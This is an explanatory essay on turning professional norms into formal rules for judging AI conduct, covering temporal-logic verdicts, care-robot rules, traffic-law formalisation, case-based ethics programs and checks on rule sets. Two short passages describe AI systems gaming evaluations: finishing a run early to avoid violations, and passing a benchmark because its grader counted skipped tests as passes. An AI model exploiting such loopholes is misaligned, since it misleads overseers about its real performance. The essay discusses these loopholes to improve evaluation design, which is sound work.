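Amjad and colleagues also prove that formula progression, a common way of computing the verdict, is correct. After each event, the program rewrites the formula to cover only what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, a duty to "notify within 24 hours" at hour 2 becomes "notify within 16 hours" at hour 10. If the run ends there, the evaluator can see from the remaining formula exactly what was still required.

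Strictly, three-valued LTL would leave even trace A inconclusive, because the formula begins with "always" and no finite trace can confirm a norm that applies for ever. For example, the client might overrule another warning at hour 80 and hear nothing more about it. The evaluator should therefore give a verdict for each occasion on which the duty arose. For a standing prohibition such as N3, the evaluator should report only that the system complied during the run.

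The verdict also depends on why a run ended. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. If the firm's software shuts the reviewer down for good when a project closes, and the project closes at hour 10, no possible continuation contains a notice and the verdict is already "violated". If the run ended because the evaluator ran out of time, the verdict is undetermined. Without that distinction, a system could avoid violations by finishing early. For runs that the evaluator controls, the easiest way to avoid undetermined verdicts is to run a simulated clock past the longest deadline.

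### The SLEEC rule language

Few engineers or lawyers will read a formula full of boxes and diamonds. The SLEEC language, which its developers designed together with ethicists, lawyers and other non-specialists, expresses timed rules in near-English. In simplified form, with optional parts in square brackets and repeatable ones in braces, its grammar is:

```
rule      ::=  when EVENT [and condition] then response
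               { unless condition [then response] }
response  ::=  EVENT [within TIME] [otherwise response]
            |  not EVENT [within TIME]
```

Events, such as an alarm, happen at a moment and start with a capital letter. Measures, such as whether the user is busy, are values that the system can read at any time, and they start with a small letter. This removes the ambiguity about "overruled", since the encoder has to declare it as one or the other. Calinescu and colleagues publish three rules for the care robot ALMI:

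| Rule | when | then | within | unless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser | 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | – |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

R2 is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". It can conflict with R3 if a fire starts while someone on the floor is refusing help. R1 has an easily overlooked gap. If the user is busy at mealtime, the robot complies by issuing RemindLater, but none of the three rules requires it to ever deliver the reminder.

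Calinescu and colleagues also show how a tool finds a violation of R3 in a model of the robot. In this model, the designers have let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. Each "tock" in the trace marks one minute. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. Three tocks pass before it abandons the ingredients, and two more pass before it checks for assent and calls for help, for a total of five minutes when R3 allows four. Every action in the trace is correct, so a check that ignored timing would have missed the violation.

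When more than one "unless" condition in a rule is true, the last true one takes precedence. Assadi and Inverardi consider "unless" ambiguous and replace it with if-then-else, where the first true condition takes precedence. Anyone translating between the two has to reverse the order of the exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds a scope, such as a hospital or the night shift, and a rule applies only within its scope.

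The word "otherwise" introduces a fallback. In an example from Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, a robot that meets a patient must examine the patient within 30 minutes, otherwise visit within a further 5. It would be tempting to write contrary-to-duty norms this way:

```
when ClientOverrules and danger
then NotifyEngineer within 24 hours
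otherwise ReportOmission within 2 hours
```

But under the formal definitions in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), a system fulfils the whole rule if it misses the first duty and performs the fallback. The results would not show the original silence, so the encoder should write two rules.

The definitions also need care with unfinished traces. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has 30 minutes to open the curtains, and a trace that contains only the request. On the ordinary reading, the trace fails because the curtains never open. Their separate "bounded" reading records that the robot hasn't yet broken the rule. For a prohibition, a trace that stops before any forbidden act passes on the ordinary reading. An evaluator who applied that reading to interrupted runs would be too harsh on duties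 and too lenient on prohibitions. In both cases the verdict should be undetermined until the time is up. Feng and colleagues also treat a missing time limit as zero, so a duty without a deadline is due at once.

### By how much a system met or missed a rule

The notice in Trace B was four hours late, and a notice sent three weeks later would get the same verdict. Signal temporal logic, which applies temporal operators to measured quantities, can distinguish the two. It assigns each rule a robustness value, which is positive if the system met the rule and negative if it broke it. The value is further from zero the further the system was from the boundary between meeting the rule and breaking it.

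*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate robustness. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, the value at each moment is 80 minus the speed. "Always" takes the lowest value over the trace, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. In the paper's example, a car reaches a top speed of 85 km/h, so the rule "always below 80" has a robustness of 80 − 85 = −5. Sun and colleagues report +5 because they search for violations and so score the opposite formula, "eventually above 80".

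Notification is a yes-or-no event with no natural scale, but the encoder can measure the wait instead. If w is the number of hours since the client overruled the warning, counted until the system notifies the engineer, the rule is that w always stays below 24:

- Trace A: the longest wait is 20 − 2 = 18 hours, so the robustness is 24 − 18 = +6.
- Trace B: the longest wait is 30 − 2 = 28 hours, so the robustness is 24 − 28 = −4.

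The positive values are useful too, because a system that usually complies with only ten minutes to spare will probably miss the deadline eventually. But "always" keeps only the worst moment, so one second at 85 km/h scores the same as an hour at that speed. "And" takes the lowest value even when the values have different units. If a car is 5 km/h too fast and 3 metres too close to the car in front, the combined value is −5, but it would be about −10 if the encoder had measured the gap in feet. An evaluator who wants to use robustness in a score has to put the values on a common scale first.

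### Traffic rules

Road traffic is the best-developed test of these methods. The rules are public, courts have interpreted many of the vague ones, and researchers have recorded thousands of people driving. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, formalized the German rules for dual carriageways. They divided each rule into a premise and a conclusion, looked for exceptions in the rest of the regulations, and added the negation of each exception to the premise, so every formula has the form □(premise → conclusion).

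The ban on passing on the right shows the result. Its premise excludes dense traffic, special lanes such as acceleration lanes, and built-up areas other than motorways. Its conclusion forbids a sequence:

¬(behind ∧ ○(behind U (right U in_front)))

A car breaks the rule if it starts behind another car, stays behind until it is on that car's right, and stays on the right until it is in front.

Esterle and colleagues also had to give every term in their formulas a measurable meaning, which was harder than writing the formulas. The regulations require a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking, and the only figure the researchers found was a court's minimum difference of 10 km/h for lorries, which they applied to cars. They counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 metres. They also found a contradiction in the regulations, which give traffic on the main carriageway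 the right of way but also require it to let merging cars in one by one where a lane ends.

They then checked recorded traffic from one merging point in Germany and one in China against six formalised rules. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording broke the merging rule, compared with over 2% in the Chinese one. German drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4%. In both places, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

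That last figure depends on the denominator. In Esterle and colleagues' formula, a lane change takes up a single moment, so violations make up almost none of the total driving time. They consider it more informative to divide by only the time when the rule's premise was true. The choice of denominator also matters for the balcony reviewer. If it checks 1,000 drawings, clients overrule ten warnings about danger, and it keeps quiet about five of them, it violated N1 on 0.5% of drawings but on half the occasions when N1 applied.

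Later work covered more driving situations and took more account of how courts and drivers interpret the rules. According to a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Maierhofer and colleagues formalised rules for motorways and then for urban intersections, and lawyers helped match the formulas to court decisions. Other researchers set thresholds from hundreds of recorded lane changes, allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits, or used robustness values to predict which drivers were about to break a rule.

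Sun and colleagues examined 60 Chinese traffic laws to test automated cars. They could express 57 of the laws, but their simulator could test only 24, none of them a motorway law. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated test cases caused accidents. The researchers gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so poor detection can't explain the failures.

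Some of the 14 may be less serious than they sound, because the encoding turns permissions into duties. The Chinese law allows cars to go at a green light and lets those already past the stop line continue on yellow. Sun and colleagues' formulas require the car to be moving within two time steps in both situations. A car that hesitates breaks the formula, though it may only have failed to do something the law allows.

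### What a human violation rate tells an evaluator

A high violation rate among human drivers is first a reason to check the encoding. Esterle and colleagues say that a rate near 100% would probably mean an error in the formula, and the recordings helped them correct their definitions. The one-in-four rate for lane changes is harder to interpret, because many drivers may cut in too closely or the formula may require more room than a court would. Esterle and colleagues had not yet asked lawyers to check their analysis, and they left the search for violations reported in error to later work.

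Some apparent violations are lawful. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms* (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that has to cross a solid line to get past an obstacle. The German regulations as written forbid this, but the courts allow it. The exception doesn't cover overtaking a moving vehicle, so a program that checks only whether the car crossed a solid line can't distinguish the lawful case from the unlawful one. If many competent people appear to break a norm in the same circumstances, whoever encodes it should look for an unwritten exception.

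Once the encoding is sound, the human rate gives a baseline. A self-driving car that is too close 8% of the time is no worse in that respect than the German drivers, but it still violates the norm. The norm sets the standard, and the baseline shows only whether replacing people with the machine would make things better or worse. The comparison requires the same formula, the same thresholds and similar situations. The German and Chinese figures come from two different roads, so they don't show that Chinese drivers are more careful. The comparison also means little if the encoder took the threshold from human behaviour. If the minimum gap is the one that 95% of drivers keep, then 5% of drivers will violate it by construction.

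For most professions, an evaluator would have to create the human baseline. Cameras can record every car at a junction, but a dispute between an engineer and a client may leave only a few emails, and an engineer who kept quiet may leave no record. The evaluator could give practising engineers the same simulated balcony project as the AI system and apply the same formula to both. Engineers who know they are being watched will probably report the danger more promptly than they would at work, so this baseline would be stricter than ordinary practice.

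## Deriving rules from decided cases and expert judgements

N2, the duty to notify an outside authority, depends on the word "appropriate", which NSPE's Code does not define. The opinions of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review are the best evidence of what engineers mean by it, so anyone encoding N2 as a rule has to derive the rule from decided cases. A program can search for conditions that reproduce the experts' answers in past cases, or the evaluator can find the decided cases closest to the new one and reason from them.

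### Learning a principle from four refusals

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several duties, and that a stronger duty can override any of them in a particular case. He left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried to derive a procedure for this from ethicists' answers to particular cases. Their program, MedEthEx, covers a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

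Each action gets a score on each of three duties. Scores for avoiding harm and doing good run from −2 (a serious violation) to +2. For respecting autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

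MedEthEx learned from four cases. The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy, and the last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
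| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient denies having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Reversing the signs of a difference gives a negative example, in which the wrong action takes the place of the right one. The program then used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that hold in every positive example and in no negative one. Here each rule sets lower bounds on the differences. Let h, g and a be the differences between action X and action Y in avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Leaving out bounds that every case meets, MedEthEx learned that X is preferable to Y if at least one of these rules holds:

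1. a ≥ 3
2. h ≥ −1, g ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
3. h ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
4. g ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

The bounds come from the negative examples. Rule 3 has to cover case 3 (+2, +2, −2) but not the reverse of case 2 (0, +2, −2), which differs from case 3 only in harm, so h must be above 0. The bound on a excludes the reverse of case 1 (+4, +4, −3). In words, the worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

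Suppose a new patient refuses a drug because he misread the leaflet, and going without it will probably do him some harm but won't otherwise affect his quality of life. Trying again scores (+1, 0, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−1, 0, +1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives (+2, 0, −2), which satisfies rule 3. Subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 0, +2), which satisfies none of the rules, so the worker should try again.

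The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because there are two levels of autonomy and three levels each of harm and lost benefit. The four rules give exactly one answer in each case, with "accept" in eleven and "try again" in seven. Covering every case from four examples is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right. The judgements came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, and Anderson and colleagues do not report having an outside panel judge the other fourteen cases.

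Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties and choosing the action with the greatest sum. This description is wrong, because no set of weights can reproduce even the four training cases. If the weights are H, G and A, case 3 requires 2H + 2G > 2A, so H + G must be greater than A. Case 1 requires 3A > 4H + 4G, but 4H + 4G is already greater than 4A, so no positive A works. The scoring scale is partly responsible, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.75 would give the right answer in all eighteen cases.

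The scores also contain much of the ethical judgement. Ethicists who disagree about whether depression makes a refusal less than fully autonomous will score case 4 differently, and the rules will return different answers. MedEthEx asks its user a series of questions to arrive at each score, but somebody still has to answer them. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that several such systems use very simple methods to gather evidence, or assume that the facts arrive in a usable form.

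### GenEth and its test

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma with two possible actions. The program starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names its relevant features and marks the better action. GenEth then adds the corresponding duties and widens the scale of scores when a new case requires it.

One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. Six cases produced five duties and the following principle. Action X is preferable to action Y if at least one of these holds:

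- X is better by at least 1 on staying in lane.
- X is better by at least 1 on preventing collisions.
- X is better by at least 1 on preventing imminent harm to people.
- X is better by at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit, and worse by no more than 1 on preventing harm.
- X is worse by no more than 1 on each of staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

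When a driver speeds to hospital with a passenger, taking control is better by 2 on the speed limit but worse by 2 on preventing harm, so it fails the fourth condition. Leaving the driver alone satisfies the third condition. If the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason, taking control is no worse on preventing harm, so it satisfies the fourth condition.

The principle agrees with all six cases but can contradict itself on others. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid hurting a cyclist. Taking control is better by 2 on staying in lane and worse by 2 on preventing harm. The first condition makes taking control preferable and the third makes leaving the driver alone preferable, so each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every interaction and expect more cases to refine the principle. Until then, an evaluator should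 apply a learned principle in both directions and return "undetermined" unless exactly one action is preferable.

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions and compared their answers with the program's. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, responding to refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Guessing between two actions would match the program about half the time.

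Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on each of the 28 questions, which is probably the best result in the study. But at least one ethicist dissented on eleven of them, and the most contested domain was refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Ethicists also don't set the standard for engineers, so an evaluator of engineers' professional conduct would need cases judged by the Board, or by engineers whom the profession would accept in its place.

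### Comparing a new case with precedents

A principle learned from cases leaves out most of their details. The engineer in the Board's 1990 opinion worked for a lawyer, and the town supervisor in another opinion promised to look into the matter but did nothing. A score between −2 and +2 records neither detail. Systems that reason from precedents keep such details and look for earlier cases that share them.

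McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to define an abstract principle so that people can apply it by deduction. But experts often link a principle to particular facts when they justify a decision. Together, these links define the principle extensionally, that is, by its instances. On this view, part of the meaning of section II.1.a is that it applied to the engineer in the 1990 opinion.

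McLaren's program, SIROCCO, links provisions of the engineering code to facts in Board decisions. Given a new case, it predicts which provisions and past cases are relevant, so that whoever judges the case can consult them. It doesn't judge the case itself. SIROCCO did better than a version McLaren tested without the information about how experts had applied the principles, and better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions.

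SIROCCO depended on an analysis of a large set of cases before it could retrieve anything. ProEthica, which Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, introduced, gives much of that work to a language model. An ontology, meaning a formal set of concepts and their definitions, limits what the model may extract. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, show it at work on the Board's opinion about AI-drafted plans. The model goes through the text three times, and a user reviews the results of each pass:

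| Pass | Components, with the number of items extracted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles (4), states (16), resources (29) | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
| Norms | Principles (18), obligations (18), constraints (18), capabilities (20) | Verify designs generated by AI |
| Time | Events (3), actions (7) | The client requests an AI design |

In this example the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and corrected one causal chain. ProEthica then found two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the design. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 precedents.

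An encoder could use such output as a first draft of norm records, but would need to cut it. The Board listed nine provisions in that opinion, so somebody has to check which of the eighteen obligations the Board relied on. The encoder would also have to remove any obligation from the Board's discussion that conflicts with its conclusion.

Rauch's first paper reports that preliminary tests of ProEthica were encouraging but gives no figures. In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, a book chapter dated next year, Rauch and Weber (2027) tested the system on 119 cases and counted how often it recovered the precedents that the Board had cited. Methods that used the nine components recovered them at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection and did better than comparing whole sections of text. How good this result is depends on the random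 rate. If a system listed ten of the other 118 cases, for instance, random selection would find 8.5% of the cited precedents, and 3 to 8 times that would be 25% to 68%.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) adds a second study, in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of the system's five views of a case helpful. Both studies fit the tool's purpose of helping professionals and ethics committees review cases, but neither measures whether ProEthica can reach the right verdict.

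Using ProEthica to judge an AI system would take considerably more work. Somebody would have to turn the system's trace into a case description, and the ontology would need a role for an AI system that has its own duties, since the AI in the worked example is a tool the engineer uses. ProEthica would also need a way to derive a verdict from similar precedents. To test this, an evaluator should remove the Board's discussion and conclusion from each opinion and check whether ProEthica reaches the same conclusion from the facts. The Board's reasoning may reveal both the answer and the precedents, and a new case would not include it.

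### What two opinions imply for the balcony

Two Board opinions are most relevant to whether the building department was an appropriate authority. The scores below run from 0 to 2 and are only illustrative. The Board thought the roof might endanger only the owner, so the roof case's second score is 0.

| Case | Danger is imminent | Others besides the client exposed | Notify the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
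| Defects in the tenants' building | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Homeowner's overloaded roof | 0 | 0 | Not yet |
| Balcony in the drawings | 0 | 2 | ? |

A learner that raises lower bounds until the rule no longer covers the roof case can easily do so in two ways. It can require imminence of at least 1, which means the balcony reviewer had no duty to write to the department, or exposure of at least 1, which means the reviewer did have that duty. Both rules fit both decisions, so whether the balcony reviewer violated N2 by staying silent would depend on which column the program tried first.

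A stricter use of precedent avoids the accident. A decision that an engineer must notify extends to any case at least as serious on every factor, and a decision that the engineer need not notify yet extends to any case no more serious on any factor. The balcony is less serious than the tenants' building on imminence and more serious than the roof on exposure, so neither opinion applies to it and N2 stays undetermined.

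MedEthEx's rules include this cautious inference but go beyond it. Anderson and colleagues describe part of what the rules cover as somewhat speculative, because the program lets them cover a region with no known counterexamples until one turns up. This is reasonable for an adviser whose user can reject the advice, but in a model that judges conduct it could produce an accusation that no decided case supports.

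The evaluator can use this gap to choose the next question, which is how engineers would judge the balcony case itself. Their answer becomes a third decided case. If they hold that the department was an appropriate authority, the rule based on imminence is wrong, and the encoder can enter "others besides the client are exposed" as a provisional condition in N2. If they hold that it was not, the rule based on exposure is wrong. GenEth similarly suggests the type of case that would refine its principle.

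### Experts who disagree and cases that are few

Sometimes two cases have identical scores but opposite answers. Anderson and Anderson give three possible explanations. One of the answers may be wrong, the cases may differ in a feature that nobody entered, or the scale may be too coarse to show a difference in degree. GenEth detects the contradiction, but the ethicist has to resolve it. In the driving example, the team widened the scale for harm from ±1 to ±2 because of the case of the bale of hay in the road.

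This is useful discipline, but it can hide real disagreement. Any two cases differ in some way, so an encoder can always make conflicting decisions look consistent by adding a feature. A feature that separates one pair of cases and never matters again probably masks an inconsistent decision. With Board opinions, the encoder should first check whether NSPE changed the Code between the two decisions and, if that explains the difference, drop the older decision.

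If the experts simply disagree, adding a feature will not help. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely differ, and that a program can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree. Likewise, when a panel splits three to two, a judging model should return "undetermined" rather than a violation by majority vote. Anderson and Anderson also suggest attaching a degree of certainty to each condition according to the size of the majority behind it, which would let an evaluator see which verdicts rest on a narrow majority. Evaluators need to record disagreement between experts about a case separately from disagreement between encoders about how to write down the same text.

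Inductive logic programming suits small sets of cases better than most machine learning. Dyoub and colleagues point out that it can generalise from few examples because it also uses background knowledge, and that people can read and correct the rules it produces. An engineer can trace each condition to the case that made it necessary. But readable rules can still be wrong where there are no cases. On the scales GenEth ended up using in the driving example, the five differences have 18,225 possible combinations (9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9). Many of these could never occur, but with only six cases, the verdicts on most of the rest depend on the program's assumptions.

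NSPE's nearly 600 opinions form a larger set but cover many unrelated subjects. They are also a poor sample of ordinary practice, because a board has little reason to publish an opinion on a case everyone finds easy. A learner trained only on hard cases may draw its boundaries well and still get an easy case wrong. The encoder should add some easy cases on both sides of the boundary, such as a client who accepts the warning at once or a wall already falling into the street.

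### When experts accept no single right answer

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption, made so far, that experts' answers express one standard. It studies medical triage in emergencies where competent people choose differently because they value different things. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios around six attributes of a decision-maker: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for current patients, moral desert (favouring patients with more moral merit) and utilitarianism. Each scenario's writer labelled every choice as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

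The evaluator picks a target, such as high fairness, and counts how often the model chooses the option with that label. Alignment accuracy is the share of matches for each attribute, averaged over the attributes. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, scored about 50% without instructions. With a description of the target and a vote over repeated answers, it reached 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones.

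Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) ran the scenarios on newer models in *ALIGN*. In one example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the language model treated the thief first. With high moral desert as the target, it treated the other person first, which counts as correct. If a hospital's rules require staff to treat the most serious injuries first, a decision model of those rules would return "violated" for the same choice, so matching the target is very different from following a professional norm.

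Protocol focus has only three scenarios. Testing each with high and low targets gives six decisions, so a single decision moves the score by 17 points. Yet protocol focus has the same weight in the average as utilitarianism, which has 21 scenarios.

Alignment accuracy is still useful where a profession leaves a choice open. If a guideline permits two treatments, a decision model should return "complied" for both. A hospital may still want to know whether the system chooses between them as its own doctors would. The evaluator should check the norms first and measure agreement only among the choices they permit. Otherwise, a system could score well for agreeing with a doctor who ignores the protocol.

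## Testing the decision model before using it

A tired human marker may misjudge a few traces, but a decision model with a wrong line gives the wrong result for every trace with the same facts, whichever AI system produced it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an example when they audited the marking programs of several benchmarks for AI agents. They dropped all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its program counted skipped tests as passes, so an agent could get credit for unchecked work.

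Suppose that in the balcony case, supports should count as dangerous if they carry less than 100% of the prescribed load, but the encoder types 50% instead. The balcony's supports carry 60%, so N1 would no longer apply, and every system that kept quiet would get "not applicable". Comparing systems would not expose the mistake, because they would all look equally good.

### Four faults in the rules themselves

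The cheapest checks need little more than the rules and a computer. Calinescu and colleagues distinguish four faults that such checks can find, and each distorts the verdicts of a judging model in its own way:

| Fault | Meaning | Effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, no conduct obeys both rules | A system violates a rule whatever it does |
| Redundancy | Obeying one rule always means obeying another | One act can count as two violations |
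| Insufficiency | The rules allow conduct that they ought to prevent | Harmful conduct passes |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules forbid conduct that the job requires | Proper conduct fails |

A program can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs people to list the harmful conduct that the rules should prevent and the ordinary work that they should allow.

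The balcony norms are insufficient. Suppose the list of harmful conduct includes "the system knows that people are in danger, and no engineer hears of it". If the client never replies to the warning, N1 doesn't apply, and the system can start the next drawing without breaking any norm. The encoder can't fix this alone, because the wording comes from NSPE's Code. Engineers would have to decide whether a client who ignores a warning has overruled it.

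N3 is too restrictive if the encoder defines "reveal" as sending project information to anyone, because the system's routine reports to its own firm would then count as violations. Limiting the definition to recipients other than the firm and the client fixes this.

N3 and N4 are nearly redundant. A system that leaks a client's technical processes breaks both, so one leak would count twice in a score. A strict redundancy check would miss this pair because N3 has an exception that N4 lacks, so obeying N3 doesn't always mean obeying N4. The person encoding the norms has to look for such overlaps by hand.

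### The fire alarm and the fall

The care robot ALMI's rules contain a conflict that depends on timing. Rule R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Rule R3 requires a call within four minutes of a fall, but if the user refuses help, it forbids a call for four minutes. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. Whether the robot can obey both rules depends on when the smoke alarm sounds:

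| Alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by | Time left after R3's ban ends | Can the robot obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | None | No |
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | None | No |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | None | No |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Minute 4 to minute 5 | Yes |
| Minute 4 | Minute 6 | Minute 4 to minute 6 | Yes |

The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. These times come from the published rule table, but in their prose Calinescu and colleagues describe a three-minute ban and a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes. With a three-minute ban, the same calculation gives a conflict only if the alarm sounds in the first minute. If it sounds later, the robot still has time to call after the ban ends.

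They fix this by cutting the ban to one minute. After an alarm at minute 0, the robot can then make the call between minute 1 and minute 2. Any ban shorter than two minutes would work. But a user who refuses help can now rely on that refusal for only one minute, and a call about a fire may be delayed by up to a minute. Exempting fires from the ban would avoid both problems.

Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over the ban in their description of the robot's software, but not in the revised rule. If a fire made the robot call for help 30 seconds after the fall, an evaluator who applied the revised rule literally would find a violation, although the software had worked as its designers intended.

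Two tools automate these checks. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a notation for timed sequences of events and uses a model checker to explore what can happen. It compares rules two at a time and detects conflicts and redundancies, including the one between R2 and R3. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole rule set into first-order logic and searches for traces that satisfy it. It detects all four faults, and it exposed the rule under which ALMI would never call on behalf of an unconscious person. If no such trace exists, it reports the reasons in the same near-English language as the rules.

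Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three rules. Suppose a system must notify either the engineer or the building department, must not contact the engineer at night, and must not contact the department without consent. At night and without consent, it can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

An encoder can also check whether the model has the properties it ought to have. Singh (2022) did this in *Automated Kantian Ethics* for an encoding of Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims that everyone could adopt. Singh wrote the expected properties as formulas, and a theorem prover searched for a proof or counterexample for each. Singh also showed that the principle is inconsistent if it covers empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", and so excluded them.

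Singh acknowledges that a maxim of lying for easy money still passes the test if it applies only to people called John Doe, because the encoding can't distinguish morally relevant circumstances from irrelevant ones. For the balcony norms, the encoder could at least require that changing only the client's name never changes a verdict.

### When several people encode the same text

A model can pass every logical check and still misrepresent its source. One way to find such errors is to have several people encode the text separately. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tried this with a speed limit, about the simplest norm available, in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets for the same hour-long commute, using the same recorded speeds and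 speed limits. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers differed partly over whether to follow the letter of the law or tolerate small excesses, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They also had to decide whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, five minutes of speeding could mean one ticket or 300. The balcony norms don't specify how to count repeated violations either. If a client rejects the same warning three times and the system never tells the engineer, one encoder may count a single violation of N1 and another may count three.

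Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub reports that all but one said no, and that one wanted a secret exemption for herself.

The programmers had no legal training, but a program can also misstate the law when a law student helps write it. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked fifteen teams to turn the same excerpt from US bankruptcy law into an advice program. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six had a computer scientist and a law student. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that bankruptcy normally doesn't cancel: debts from fraud, family support and student loans. A debtor can have any combination of these, and the courts consider each one separately. Only two of the fifteen programs did so, one from each kind of team.

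Escher and colleagues found errors in the teams' programs by testing them with invented debtors who had more than one kind of debt. Several teams had mistakenly written their programs to let people escape a debt from fraud by enrolling in school. The law students generally understood the statute, but their instructions often left out what the program should do for someone with several debts. One student's flowchart, for example, ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program. Three kinds of debt give only eight combinations, so the teams could have tested them all.

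The excerpt also contains an open-textured term, "undue hardship". Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship, and US courts have two competing standards for deciding when it would. None of the computer science teams recognised the term as ambiguous, and six of the nine left it unresolved. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' standards but made them stricter and more definite than they are. People encoding professional norms may well do the same, because a strict threshold is easier to write than a judgement.

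All the participants were students or recent graduates, and they had at most five hours for the work. One success in six is also too few to show that a lawyer makes no difference. The details of the two successes are more useful. In one, two computer scientists argued over competing readings until they settled the question through research. In the other, the law student and the programmer kept checking each other's understanding of the statute and the code.

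Agreeing on vocabulary beforehand also seems to help. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), legally trained people encoded Australian legislation over two weeks. According to the blogger gauntlet173 in *ICAIL 2021*, the three coders agreed on a list of terms in the second week, and the similarity of their rules rose from 16% to 38%. But some of that increase may come just from using the same terms. As gauntlet173 points out, it is also unclear how much the remaining differences matter, because different code can behave the same way. One coder might treat "car in a park" as a single condition and another might split it into two, and both could get the same answer in every case.

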